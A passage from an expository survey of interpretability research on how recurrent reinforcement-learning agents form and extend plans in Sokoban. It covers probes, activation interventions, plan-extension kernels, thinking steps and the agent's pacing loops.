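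The researchers also tried levels unlike those in training, the kind of test p.b. wanted for Leela. The agent formed coherent plans for five or six boxes, although it had trained on four. It also connected boxes to targets on boards where the agent was missing, though in some of these the finished plan later faded. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a new route formed over the following steps. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five levels shown but not in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

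A network that relied on memorized whole solutions would have trouble with most of these boards. One that had learned local rules for extending a route from one square to the next would have less trouble, so the boards don't establish how general the agent's search is.

### Longer corridors take more ticks

If the agent uses extra ticks to extend its routes, it should need more ticks when the important information is further away. Bush and colleagues tested this with levels that contain a trap. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its far end, and the square at the corridor's only entrance is also a target. The agent starts beside a second box, which is next to the entrance. If the agent immediately pushes this box onto the entrance target, it fills one target but blocks the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable.

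The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted how many the agent solved with zero to five thinking steps. The last column of the table includes the three ticks the agent always runs before an action.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels | Ticks before the first free action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
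| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(The paper gives the second length as 4 in one place, apparently by mistake.)

The agent needs three more thinking steps when the corridor is twelve squares longer. Each step adds three ticks at once, so the true requirement in each row could be a little lower, and the twelve extra squares take between six and twelve ticks. If the search advances at a steady rate, it would cover one to two squares per tick. The agent's three layers of small filters could carry information roughly three squares per tick, so the search seems to be slower than the architecture allows.

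In five levels with corridors of length 14, the plan decoded after tick 3 has the agent step straight into the near box and push it onto the entrance target. Over the following steps, while the agent waits, its planned path grows backward from the far box. When the path reaches the entrance, the start of the plan changes so that the agent pushes the near box out of the way. The agent solved all five levels when given five thinking steps and none without them.

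This is the study's best evidence that the network needs more time when the plan covers a longer distance. The plan forms backward, with the steps at the far end of the corridor appearing first and the agent's choice of first move changing last.

However, the timing is inferred from the share of levels solved, and the decoded paths come from a few chosen examples. Nobody has shown from these levels that each square of the corridor corresponds to a separate tick.

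### Writing arrows into the agent

The agent might represent a plan without using it. To test for this, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weight vectors to the cell state:

**g**′(*x*,*y*) = **g**(*x*,*y*) + **w***ₖ*

Adding the vector for "right" at a square should make the network treat that square as if the plan had a right arrow there. The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which a box has a short and a long route to its target. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short option. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short option at every game step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long option until the agent had followed it. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level using the long option.

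| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path | Same, with random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent's behavior clearly depends on these representations. Random vectors with similar lengths to the trained ones had far lower averages in every row, although their results varied widely from one set to another. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box routes. The agent may choose its own path largely by avoiding certain squares.

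Interventions on box routes succeed more often with each layer, but the single-square probe reads box pushes best in layer 2. The difference probably arises because only the top layer feeds the policy directly. Vectors that were too weak or too strong also worked less well, and the same strength may suit one layer better than another. The rise from 56.2% to 80.6% is therefore poor evidence that the agent forms its box routes in layer 3. The interventions also don't show at which tick the routes form, because the researchers repeated them throughout the episode. Changing the cell state at only one tick would be closer to the patching experiments on Leela.

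Bush and colleagues tested more directly what the extra ticks accomplish, using 200 levels with the same kind of corridor trap. The agent solved none without thinking steps and the great majority with them. The researchers then gave it no thinking steps but wrote a single arrow on the entrance square, pointing into the corridor. In the corridor drawings, the backward-growing path takes many ticks to reach this square. With the arrow in place, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. This supports the idea that thinking steps help because they let the path reach the entrance.

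The researchers also tried an arrow for pushing the near box out of the way. At layer 2, this box arrow did no better than random vectors, while the path arrow worked very well. At layer 3, the box arrow did much better than the path arrow. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects, in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, a conflict between a path and a push, and that layer 3 updates the box routes. If so, the three layers do somewhat different jobs within each tick, even though the probes find the plan in all of them.

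The agent's plans and its benefit from extra thinking time also develop together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a version of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each version, they measured the probe scores and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when given five thinking steps. Versions with higher probe scores generally gained more from the extra time. So did versions whose decoded plans improved more between tick 1 and tick 15. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve early in training and would correlate even if none depended on another.

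### One tick, nine ticks and no recurrence

Bush and colleagues also trained agents with the two other arrangements of nine layer computations that Guez and colleagues had tried. DRC(1,9) has one layer and runs for nine ticks, while DRC(9,1) has nine layers and runs for one tick.

| Agent | Unseen levels solved | Extra medium levels solved with five thinking steps | Where the single-square probes read the plan well |
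|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 84.9% | 0.8% | its only layer |
| DRC(9,1) | 94.2% | 5.3% | box pushes in layers 6 to 8, agent's path in layers 8 and 9 |

In both agents, the decoded plan becomes more accurate over the five thinking steps (45 ticks for DRC(1,9) and five for DRC(9,1)). But DRC(1,9) solves only slightly more levels as a result, so a more accurate plan doesn't necessarily lead to a better outcome.

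In the three levels that Bush and colleagues show for all three designs, DRC(9,1) needs more game steps than the others to complete its plans. Interventions that wrote box arrows into DRC(9,1) worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. The researchers suspect that layer 6 changes the box routes and the next two layers only represent them. This could explain the extra game steps. If a single layer does most of the extending, DRC(9,1) can extend a route only once per game step, while a layer that runs three or nine times per step can extend it at every tick. How often that layer runs would then matter more than the total number of layer computations.

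A *ResNet* is a convolutional network in which each layer adds to the result of the one before. Unlike the DRC agents, it has no memory, so it starts again from the board at every game step. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 layers. Probes for box pushes improve until about layer 10 and probes for the agent's path until about layer 16, after which both get worse. The researchers think the network works out how to move the boxes and then what this requires of the agent. DRC(9,1) has a similar order, with box pushes readable before the agent's path. This is the clearest order across the layers of both networks, but it doesn't show whether nearer moves come before more distant ones.

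The researchers drew the ResNet's box routes after each of its first ten layers, at the start of four levels. The plan was complete by layer 10 in only two of them. One drawing resembles the DRC agent's change of target. After layer 1, the routes of both boxes on the left lead to the leftmost target, and in later layers the lower box's route leads to a different one. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists refinement as a feature of emergent planning, whether it happens across recurrent ticks or equivalent stages of computation.

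Interventions on the ResNet worked very well at layer 1, where the probes were less accurate than in the middle layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a first plan there and then refines it. Another possible reason is that an arrow written into layer 1 passes through 23 more layers, which can build the rest of the plan around it. At later layers, changing the agent's path worked better than changing a box route, which would fit with the network having already settled the box routes. The researchers had to make the vectors four times as strong as in the main experiment, and they call their evidence for planning in the ResNet preliminary.

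The decline in the ResNet's last layers resembles what Cruz found at the end of Leela. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a six-layer transformer trained on the behavior of agents pursuing hidden subgoals in a grid world. The accuracy of probes for the subgoals jumps from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network and, after enough training, falls near the output. Probing only the last layer could therefore miss much of what such networks represent about the future.

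### Mini PacMan

Sokoban is unusually well suited to growing a route from both ends, because the boxes and targets mark where each route starts and stops. Bush and colleagues therefore trained another DRC(3,3) agent on Mini PacMan, where the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Pills let the player eat the ghosts for the next 20 turns.

Bush and colleagues found little sign that this agent represents its path through the rest of the episode. Probes did better when limited to the next 16 steps, though their scores were still relatively low. A single-square probe could predict fairly well whether the agent would visit a square in that time, but a probe also needed the neighbouring squares to predict the direction. The researchers think the 16-step cutoff only roughly matches what the agent represents, because the decoded paths often end at a pill or an edible ghost, however far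 away it is.

In Mini PacMan, the decoded paths develop over successive game steps, and large parts of them change as the agent moves. Bush and colleagues describe this as forward-facing planning with a changing horizon, in contrast to the two-way growth in Sokoban. The Mini PacMan drawings show the plan only after the last tick of each game step, so they don't show how a path forms from one tick to the next.

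## The weights that extend a Sokoban plan

The drawings from Bush and colleagues show routes growing from boxes and targets. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the cause of this growth in the weights of another DRC(3,3) agent and found small filters that copy a piece of a route onto the next square, forward from a box or backward from a target. A route can advance about one square each time a layer runs, so a longer route takes more computation, whatever the order of the agent's actions.

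The researchers number the layers L0 to L2 and the ticks within a game step 0 to 2. The label L0H17 means channel 17 in the *hidden state* of L0, which is the output the layer passes on. (In Leela's labels, H stood for an attention head.)

### Channels that stand for directions

Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In a *path channel*, a strong value at a square represents a future move in a particular direction. For instance, if the path channel L0H17 is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from that square once a box arrives there.

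By the researchers' list, 20 of the 96 channels hold box pushes in a single direction and 18 hold the agent's own moves.

| Layer | Channels for box pushes | Directions | Channels for the agent's moves | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 9 | all four | 2 | up, down |
| L1 | 7 | down, left, right | 5 | up, down, right |
| L2 | 4 | up, left, right | 11 | all four |

The three layers therefore share a single plan, with more of the box routes in the bottom layer and more of the agent's path in the top one. Another 29 channels mix several directions and may fill some of the gaps. Each layer also takes input from the layer below at every tick, which helps explain why Bush and colleagues' probes found much the same plan in all three layers of their agent.

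Bush and colleagues suspected that their agent plans the box routes before its own movements, and the weights support this. The agent-down channel L1H18 copies the box-down channel L1H17, shifted one square up, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. Both channels are in L1, and a layer can read its own output only from the previous tick, so this connection adds the agent's step to the plan one tick after the push.

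Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by hand, then checked the labels with a linear regression. They predicted each channel's values from five features of the current board and twelve features of the agent's future moves. The predictions correlated with the real values at 0.66 on average for box channels and 0.51 for agent channels. Predictions from the current board alone stayed below 0.20, so the channels hold information about the future. But the unlabelled channels reached 0.40, so by this measure the labels for agent channels are not much better than no label. The researchers regard the correlations as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features can't capture a value that builds up gradually.

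### Pushes due soon and pushes due later

The agent may have to push a box right from a square now and push a box down from the same square later, and one arrow can't represent both pushes. The network handles this with *short-term* and *long-term* channels. The short-term channels predict moves well up to about ten steps ahead, and the long-term channels predict later moves well, up to the end of the episode. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the plan decoded from the same network predicted actions about 50 steps ahead.

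The split adds rough timing information to the plan, which Bush and colleagues' arrows lacked. Every layer has both kinds of channel, so the split does not assign near and distant moves to different layers.

The representation of a push can move between layers as the push becomes imminent. While a push to the right is pending at a square, the short-term right channel L0H9 suppresses the short-term down channel L1H17 there, and the long-term channel L0H14 stores the later downward push. Once the agent has pushed right, the suppression ends, and L0H14 and another channel in L0 activate L1H17. The agent's action therefore causes the downward push to appear in L1, but a researcher who saw it appear at that tick could easily mistake this for the moment when the network planned it.

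### From one square to the next

A DRC layer updates its cell state **c** and hidden state **h** at each tick as follows, where ⊙ again means multiplying entry by entry:

**c** = **f** ⊙ **c**ₚᵣₑᵥᵢₒᵤₛ + **i** ⊙ **j**

**h** = **o** ⊙ tanh(**c**)

The layer computes the four grids **f**, **i**, **j** and **o** from the encoded board, the hidden state of the layer below, and its own hidden state from the previous tick. L0 has no layer below it, so it uses L2's output from the previous tick instead. Each hidden state passes through filters, or *kernels*, that cover a square and its eight neighbours. The entries of **o** range from −1 to 1, rather than from 0 to 1 as in a standard module of this type. A channel can therefore become negative at a square, and the network uses these negative values to remove parts of a route.

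The kernels that read the encoded board start the routes. Combined with the encoder's filters, they are nine squares wide, so they can respond to a box or target up to about four squares away. Around a box, they activate squares ahead of it in the channel's direction. Around a target, they activate the squares from which pushes in that direction would lead to it. Every layer receives the encoded board at every tick, so routes can start from both the box and the target during the first tick.

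*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen the route. For pushes to the right, let *r*(*x*) be the channel's value in column *x* of one row. A forward kernel adds *a* · *r*(*x* − 1) to the input for column *x*, and a backward kernel adds *b* · *r*(*x* + 1), where *a* and *b* are learned weights. Suppose a box is in column 2 and a target is in column 8, so the finished route has pushes to the right in columns 2 to 7. If only columns 2 and 7 are active at first, one update adds columns 3 and 6, and the next adds 4 and 5. The researchers found such kernels from L0 to L1, from L1 to L2, and from L1 at one tick to L1 at the next.

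Turns need kernels that connect channels for different directions. A push to the right from column 4 brings the box to column 5, where a turn kernel can activate an upward push. Turn kernels have smaller weights than straight-line kernels, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it. The same turn kernel can extend a route forward or backward.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare these kernels to the *transition model* of a conventional planning program, which computes the position that results from each action. The comparison is reasonable for box movements, since the kernels encode where a pushed box ends up. But the kernels operate on a representation of the route and never produce a complete future board, so someone looking for a tree of future positions would not find one.

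### Walls and dead ends

The extension kernels would continue a route past its end if nothing cancelled them. When the researchers applied the rightward kernels to a finished route in L0H17, the result extended onto the squares of the box and the target. In L1H13, another channel for pushes to the right, negative contributions from the encoded board and from L0's target channels cancel this overshoot. L1 receives all of these inputs in the same update, so it can stop a route without first adding the extra square.

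Walls work in a similar way, but their negative values can also spread, because the kernels that extend a route spread negative values just as they do positive ones. This lets the network retreat from a dead end.

The researchers show this on a 20 × 20 level. A route grows backward from the target and reaches a square, D1, where it could continue straight or turn. The straight kernel is stronger, so the route continues to a wall at D2, turns there, and hits another wall at D3. In L2, the channel becomes strongly negative at D3. The negative value spreads back towards D2 and eventually weakens the route at D1, so the alternative turn can develop. This second route joins the one growing forward from the box.

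The timing in this example is more precise than in the rest of the study. The retreat from D3 is under way at tick 1 of step 5. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, place the successful route at tick 1 of step 9, which is four game steps, or twelve ticks, later. The three layers ran a total of 36 times in that interval, far more than a straight route across the board would need at one square per update. Path length alone is therefore a poor guide to planning time when a level has dead ends.

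To test the explanation, the researchers forced the values near D3 to be positive. The network no longer retreated, and its plan went straight through the wall. They then ran a similar test on 512 levels, choosing cases where part of a plan lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% (±5.0 points) of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term channels. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that short-term channels also use negative values to choose between routes and to avoid pushes that would make the level unsolvable. Excluding those cases might raise the 48.9% figure, but they don't report doing so.

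### Two routes for one box

Bush and colleagues' drawings did not explain why one of two incompatible routes fades. The weights suggest that the routes suppress each other directly. Short-term channels for different directions have negative connections at the same square, so the stronger direction weakens the others and remains the strongest.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes start with similar strength, and the slightly stronger one takes over during steps 1 and 2. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels don't compete in this way, so a push planned for later can stay active alongside a different push due now.

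The result depends partly on timing. A short route usually connects box and target sooner than a long one, becomes stronger, and suppresses the other. To separate length from timing, the researchers took a level with a short route and a long one and wrote both into the network's starting state, each with two squares left to complete. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which reached the target with a higher activation.

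The network therefore need not count the squares in a route to prefer short ones. Its training reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't seem to represent that penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues call the strength of a path channel an analogue of a value function because it determines which plan survives. They also call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained system that itself searches for good plans. It does consider alternatives and select one, but it selects more by which plan connects first and most strongly than by an estimate of total reward.

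### One action per game step

The agent must still turn a plan of many squares into a single action. Here the operations do have their own ticks:

| Operation | Where | Tick |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the move just made from the plan | path channels in all three layers | 0 |
| Mark the agent's present square | L2 | 0 |
| Select the planned move at that square | four channels in L2 | 1 |
| Spread the selected direction over the whole board | four other channels in L2 | 2 |

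After tick 2, the output stage reads the direction and chooses the action. The network extracts its next move on this fixed schedule at every game step. The schedule does not show when the move entered the plan, which may have been many steps earlier. A probe for the agent's next action could therefore succeed at tick 1 or 2 of every step and give the false impression that the network plans its nearest move last.

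### How fast a route can grow

A DRC(3,3) agent performs nine successive layer updates per game step. A kernel that reads only neighbouring squares can extend each end of a route by at most one square per update. A route of 20 squares that grows from both ends therefore needs at least ten updates, one more than a game step provides.

Two details change this estimate. The kernels that read the board can activate up to about four squares at each end of a route in the first update, so routes don't always start as single squares. Growth may also be slower than one square per update. A route that passes from layer to layer can advance three squares per tick, but one that grows only within a single layer has to wait for the next tick to extend again.

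| Growth at each end | 20 squares, starting with one square at each end | 20 squares, starting with four squares at each end |
|---|---|---|
| One square per layer update | 10 updates, in the second game step | 7 updates, in the first game step |
| One square per tick | 10 ticks, in the fourth game step | 7 ticks, in the third game step |

The calculation gives the fastest possible growth for each case. On the 8 × 8 boards used in training, a box can travel at most seven squares in a straight line, so a 20-square route has at least two turns. Turns use weaker kernels, so they should slow the route's growth further.

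Bush and colleagues' corridor levels provide a rough check, as they suggest that a plan extends by one to two squares per tick. If it extended at that rate from each end, a 20-square route would take five to ten ticks and be finished in the second, third or fourth game step. One possible reason for the slower pace is that a newly activated square starts out weak and takes several updates to activate the next one.

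Each channel is also offset from the real board by a fixed amount of up to two squares, so a single transfer between two channels can look like a jump of more than one square. The offsets cancel out when the route returns to the first channel, so they can't raise the average speed over a long path.

The whole-board averages and maxima are a more serious exception to the speed limit, and they explain how the selected direction can cover the board between ticks 1 and 2. They can carry the information that the next action is "down", or perhaps strengthen all routes at once. The speed limit therefore applies to laying out a route, but not to everything the network represents about the board.

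### Removing the memory and strengthening the kernels

Taufeeque and colleagues used their memory ablation to test how much the agent relies on a plan stored from earlier steps. On medium-difficulty levels, erasing the stored values of the 59 channels they classed as planning channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To control for the difference in group size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen planning channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

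These losses fit the speed calculation, because erasing a plan would do little harm if nine updates were always enough to rebuild it. But the test doesn't show which lost information mattered. Some of it may have been a choice between two routes rather than a long route that takes time to rebuild.

The stored plan seems to pass between game steps mainly through the hidden state. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average value at the first tick of every step, the solve rate fell by about 21%, but the agent solved no levels when they did the same to the hidden state. Bush and colleagues read and altered the plan in the cell state of their own agent. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the two states look very similar, so the plan could be readable in both even if the network relies mostly on one.

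The strongest test of the extension kernels uses levels larger than any in training. The network fails a 16 × 16 zigzag level, and on a 40 × 40 version of the dead-end level its plan fades after 10 to 15 squares. After the researchers multiplied the kernels that read the hidden states by 1.2, the network solved both levels and similar zigzags on boards up to 25 × 25.

Such a small change can matter because its effect compounds with each copy. For example, if each copy kept 80% of the previous square's strength, ten copies would leave about 11%. Kernels 1.2 times as strong would keep 96% per copy and leave about 66% after ten. The real network has other inputs and limits on its activations, so its numbers will differ. The limit of 10 to 15 squares is on distance and is separate from the limit on speed, so more ticks may not help if a route fades before it reaches the other end.

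The network's normal output stage works only on 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers used a small probe to choose actions on larger ones. The probe agreed with the normal output stage on 77.9% of actions. It may have caused some of the failures on large boards, but it can't easily explain the improvement after the kernels became stronger.

### Four more networks and some open questions

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights. They found 28 to 36 path channels in each, compared with 38 in the main network. All four had forward and backward extension kernels, and most of them clearly showed the suppression between directions. Training this design on Sokoban therefore probably produces the mechanism regularly. The researchers caution that a transformer or a network without memory might learn something different.

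They compared the networks by averaging the kernels, which can hide variation among them. One version of the paper notes that many individual kernels have the idealized pattern but that most do not. The account of one square passing its value to the next describes the kernels' combined effect better than it describes each kernel.

The researchers call their work a partial reverse-engineering, and 21 channels still have no clear meaning. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second box and then returns to the first to save steps. Their account doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch, or why moving the agent one square or slightly changing a seemingly irrelevant obstacle can change the chosen route. Both gaps limit how well the mechanism predicts the order of actions.

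### Squares of path instead of actions

The weights support a limited match between the steps of a plan, counted in squares, and the network's depth. Along a clear, straight stretch, the kernels must extend a route through neighbouring squares in order, and each extension takes at least one update, so squares further from the nearest box or target should tend to appear later.

The same rule means that the plan's growth doesn't match the order or timing of the agent's actions. Suppose a straight route of nine pushes starts with one active square at each end and grows at the same speed from both. Pushes 1 and 9 appear first, then 2 and 8, then 3 and 7, then 4 and 6, and finally 5. If the level has three more boxes, their routes can grow during the same updates, although the agent will make those pushes before or after this box's nine. The agent's walks between boxes also take up game steps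 without adding a square to any box's route.

Even when the plan is measured in squares, the weights limit how fast it can extend but don't fix when each square is added. A route may begin with several squares at once, pause at a turn, or fade before it is complete. In the dead-end level, D1 first held a downward push and later a push to the right, so the square joined the plan before its final direction appeared.

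## Plans that take several game steps to form

A DRC(3,3) agent must act after every third tick, even if its plan is incomplete. In many Sokoban levels, the plan keeps forming for several game steps, often while the agent is already walking. Guez and colleagues found the first sign of this when their agents solved more levels with extra time before the first move.

### The same picture ten times

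Guez and colleagues took trained networks and replaced up to ten of their first actions with one that has no effect. The board stayed the same, so each network ran its usual ticks on the same picture at each of these steps. On 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, the DRC networks improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory is a flat list of numbers instead of a grid, did not improve.

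The number of ticks built into a network is a less reliable guide. When Guez and colleagues trained two designs directly on medium-difficulty levels, DRC(9,1), which runs only one tick per action, solved 94% after a billion steps, while DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%. On unfamiliar levels with seven boxes instead of four, the performance of DRC(1,1), which has a single layer update per action, dropped by 18.5%, compared with 3.5% for DRC(3,3). But DRC(3,3) also has more layers and parameters, so its advantage can't be attributed to ticks alone.

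Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist" approach, looking for three properties of a planner: it should handle new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. They deliberately avoided defining planning by the network's inner workings. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it leaves open what the extra ticks do. The network might use them to lengthen a plan, or its memory might just need a few ticks to settle at the start of a level. Bush and colleagues started from the same gap and asked whether such an agent plans or relies on complex learned heuristics.

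### Six thinking steps

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a team at the research organisation FAR.AI repeated the test. Six thinking steps, or 18 extra ticks, raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%, but going up to 16 steps lowered it slightly. The team also compared the *return*, or total reward, for each level with and without the six steps.

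| Outcome | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.87% |
| Solved only without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both ways, higher return with thinking steps | 18.98% |
| Solved both ways, same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both ways, lower return with thinking steps | 5.26% |
| Solved neither way | 16.50% |

In half of the levels, the extra time changed nothing. The agent may have finished its plan within the first three ticks, or it may have started walking with an incomplete plan and finished it on the way. We can't tell which from the solve rate.

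Levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions. The agent's thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a conventional search algorithm, had to examine in each level. Thinking time therefore seems to depend more on the length of the solution than on how many alternatives a conventional program would have to check, which fits a network that extends routes square by square.

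In one level, the agent without thinking steps first pushes one box a square to the right. It then tries to push a second box to its target and blocks the way for a third, which makes the level unsolvable. With six thinking steps, it starts with the second box, leaves room for the others and solves the level.

### A greedy agent

Without extra thinking time, the agent tends to push a box onto a target as soon as it can, even where this ruins the rest of the level. The FAR.AI team looked at levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without any. In the failed attempts, the first box reached a target about four steps earlier than in the successful ones. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the same research, reports that with thinking time the agent placed the first three boxes in these levels later but the fourth sooner.

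The researchers accept a simpler explanation for some of the effect, which is that the forced wait prevents disastrous early moves. But even without thinking steps, the first box takes more than six steps on average to reach a target, so in many levels the harmful push must come later than that.

The reward encourages haste because the agent loses 0.1 per step and training discounts future rewards by 3% per step. The bonus of 10 for completing a level is therefore worth about 4.0 at the start if the agent earns it at step 30, and about 3.3 if it earns it at step 36. A forum post by the researchers, also called *Pacing Outside the Box*, suggests that greed may be "bounded-rational" because an agent can gain by solving fewer levels more quickly.

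The benefit of thinking time also changes during training. Most of the benefit appears within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. After that, it keeps growing on hard levels but shrinks on medium ones. The researchers suspect that the network learns better heuristics for medium levels, perhaps including when to be greedy and when to take more time. If so, the number of ticks needed to form a plan depends on the agent's stage of training as well as on the level.

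### Fifty steps ahead

The FAR.AI team used Bush and colleagues' square-by-square probes to look for the plan. Their box-direction probe reads both the cell state and the hidden state and reached an F1 score of 86.4%. It predicts box moves about 50 steps before they happen, or about 150 ticks at three ticks per step. The median training level takes 30 steps to solve, so a decoded plan can cover an entire level.

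The researchers also edited the activations so that a probe would read a different direction. Editing a box direction made the agent push the box in the new direction in 43.7% of cases on average. It did not do so when the new push would obviously have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 77.8% when the researchers counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Editing the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases. Bush and colleagues had far more success changing the agent's path, but in levels they had designed to offer a second path.

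A plan that reaches far ahead can form quickly. The team's ResNet has no memory, yet a probe on all its layers predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. Its plan improved through the early and middle layers within a single game step, but not from one game step to the next.

The evidence that the DRC agent's plan forms slowly is that it grows over the thinking steps. The researchers measured the plan's length by adding up the chains of arrows that start at boxes and by counting all the squares with an arrow, and both measures rise. The F1 score also rises, mostly in the first few steps, which suggests that the extra arrows aren't just wrong guesses. The researchers had expected the plan to be unstable early on and left the first five steps of each episode out of the probe's training data.

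DRC(1,1) is the clearest case. It has one layer and one tick per action, so its plan can't develop between ticks of the same game step. Its decoded plan still gets longer and more accurate over successive thinking steps. The plan, with an F1 score of 72.3%, is worse than DRC(3,3)'s, mainly for distant pushes.

### Walking before the plan is ready

The researchers built a small level with one box next to a target and two equally good paths from the agent to the box. The agent takes three steps right while its decoded path is still growing towards the box. When the path connects to the box, the agent turns round and goes left.

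The researchers then wrote arrows for one of the two paths into the activations at the first game step only, and the agent committed to that path. The edit therefore influenced actions at later steps, after the network had run many more ticks without further interference. This is direct evidence that the agent's memory carries a plan across actions.

The network can still replace a plan held in its memory when it finds a better one. On an almost empty level, the researchers forced an awkward box route for four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped at the fifth step, the agent quickly switched to a route with fewer turns.

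### Pacing

At the start of some levels, the agent walks in a loop and returns to its starting point without touching a box, despite a penalty of 0.1 per step. The researchers call this *pacing* and count a cycle whenever the game returns to an earlier state. They found 13,702 cycles on medium-difficulty levels, after merging those that overlapped. According to a later presentation by Taufeeque and colleagues, the median cycle starts at step 4.

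Each step the agent walks in a loop gives the network three more ticks, and walking is safe because only pushes can make a level unsolvable. The researchers therefore suggest that the agent paces to gain computing time before it commits to a push. If they are right, giving the agent the same extra time in another way should make the pacing unnecessary.

Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles that begin in the first five steps. For DRC(1,1), thinking steps removed more than 60%.

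In a closer test, the researchers replaced individual cycles of *N* steps by making the agent stand still for *N* steps instead. They then compared its behavior with what it had done after the real cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the agent followed the same course for at least 30 steps, the median solution length for a training level.

The summary by Taufeeque and colleagues reports that 82.39% of cycles disappeared in this test. More precisely, the paper reports that the agent did not cycle during the *N* steps after the wait in 82.4% of cases, compared with 98.8% after a real cycle. So waiting replaces pacing in most cases but not all. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers merged overlapping cycles into one, which makes another cycle less likely to begin as soon as a counted one ends.

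The decoded box plan improves more than 60% faster while the agent paces in cycles. Its F1 score rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.84 at the same point in the episode in levels where the agent was not cycling. The agent probably paces in levels where its plan is still poor, and a poor plan has more room to improve, so the difference doesn't show that walking in a loop speeds up the computation.

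These tests are good evidence that the network uses the time, but weaker evidence that training produced the loops for that purpose. The agent that turned round after three steps had acted on an unfinished plan, then changed direction when the plan was complete. Some loops could arise in the same way, and thinking steps would remove those too. A probe for whether the agent is currently in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, so the network does not seem to represent pacing itself.

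The researchers argue that training would have eliminated the loops if they were merely a harmful mistake, because the ResNet almost never cycles after the same amount of training. But a network without memory can get stuck in a loop forever, since it receives the same input each time it returns. Training therefore penalised the ResNet's cycles much more heavily than the DRC agent's, because the DRC agent can leave a loop once its memory has changed.

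### Larger boards and longer waits

The network's recurrent layers can run on a board of any size, but its output stage can't, so the FAR.AI team replaced that stage with a simple rule that has seven learned numbers. The rule combines the readings of linear probes that predict the next action from each square of the top layer. On training levels, the rule agreed with the original output 83% of the time. The team then tested the modified network on public collections of Sokoban levels, many with more than four boxes, and limited it to 1,000 steps on large levels.

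| Board size | Levels solved without thinking steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides at most 10 | 180 of 482 | 37% |
| One side longer than 10 | 30 of 203 | 15% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 59 of 480 | 12% |

The network also fails most of the small levels, so size is only part of the difficulty. Still, it was trained only on boards no larger than 10 × 10, and some of the large levels it solves are hard.

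Extra thinking time helped only a little on large boards, although longer routes should need more ticks. The researchers tried between 2 and 128 thinking steps. Most collections gained a little from two to four steps and nothing from more. Even with the best number of steps for each collection, the total for boards with both sides longer than 10 rose only from 59 to 67.

A few levels give very different results. The agent solves one level from the XSokoban collection only after 128 thinking steps, which means 384 ticks before its first move. It solves another from the same collection with none. It also solves one level with up to 16 thinking steps but fails it with 32 or more. Board size is therefore a poor guide to how long a plan takes to form, and a plan can get worse if the network keeps computing.

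The team also built zigzag levels, in which the agent has to move boxes through a series of vertical lanes. It solved levels of up to 15 × 15, with five lanes. On larger ones, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route. Lack of time is an unlikely reason, because the network gets three more ticks with every step the agent takes. A better explanation is that routes weaken over distance, which Taufeeque and colleagues later countered by strengthening the network's kernels.

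Extra time does not fix some faults in the plan itself. On one ordinary training level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes one box onto the target, moves it off to make room for the other, and starts again.

### Two numbers for every date

Because the agent's memory carries over between actions, a tick number alone does not say how long a plan has been forming. Suppose we count both game steps and ticks from zero, and include any thinking steps in the count. By the end of tick *n* of step *t*, a DRC(3,3) network has completed

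ticks since the start of the level = 3*t* + *n* + 1

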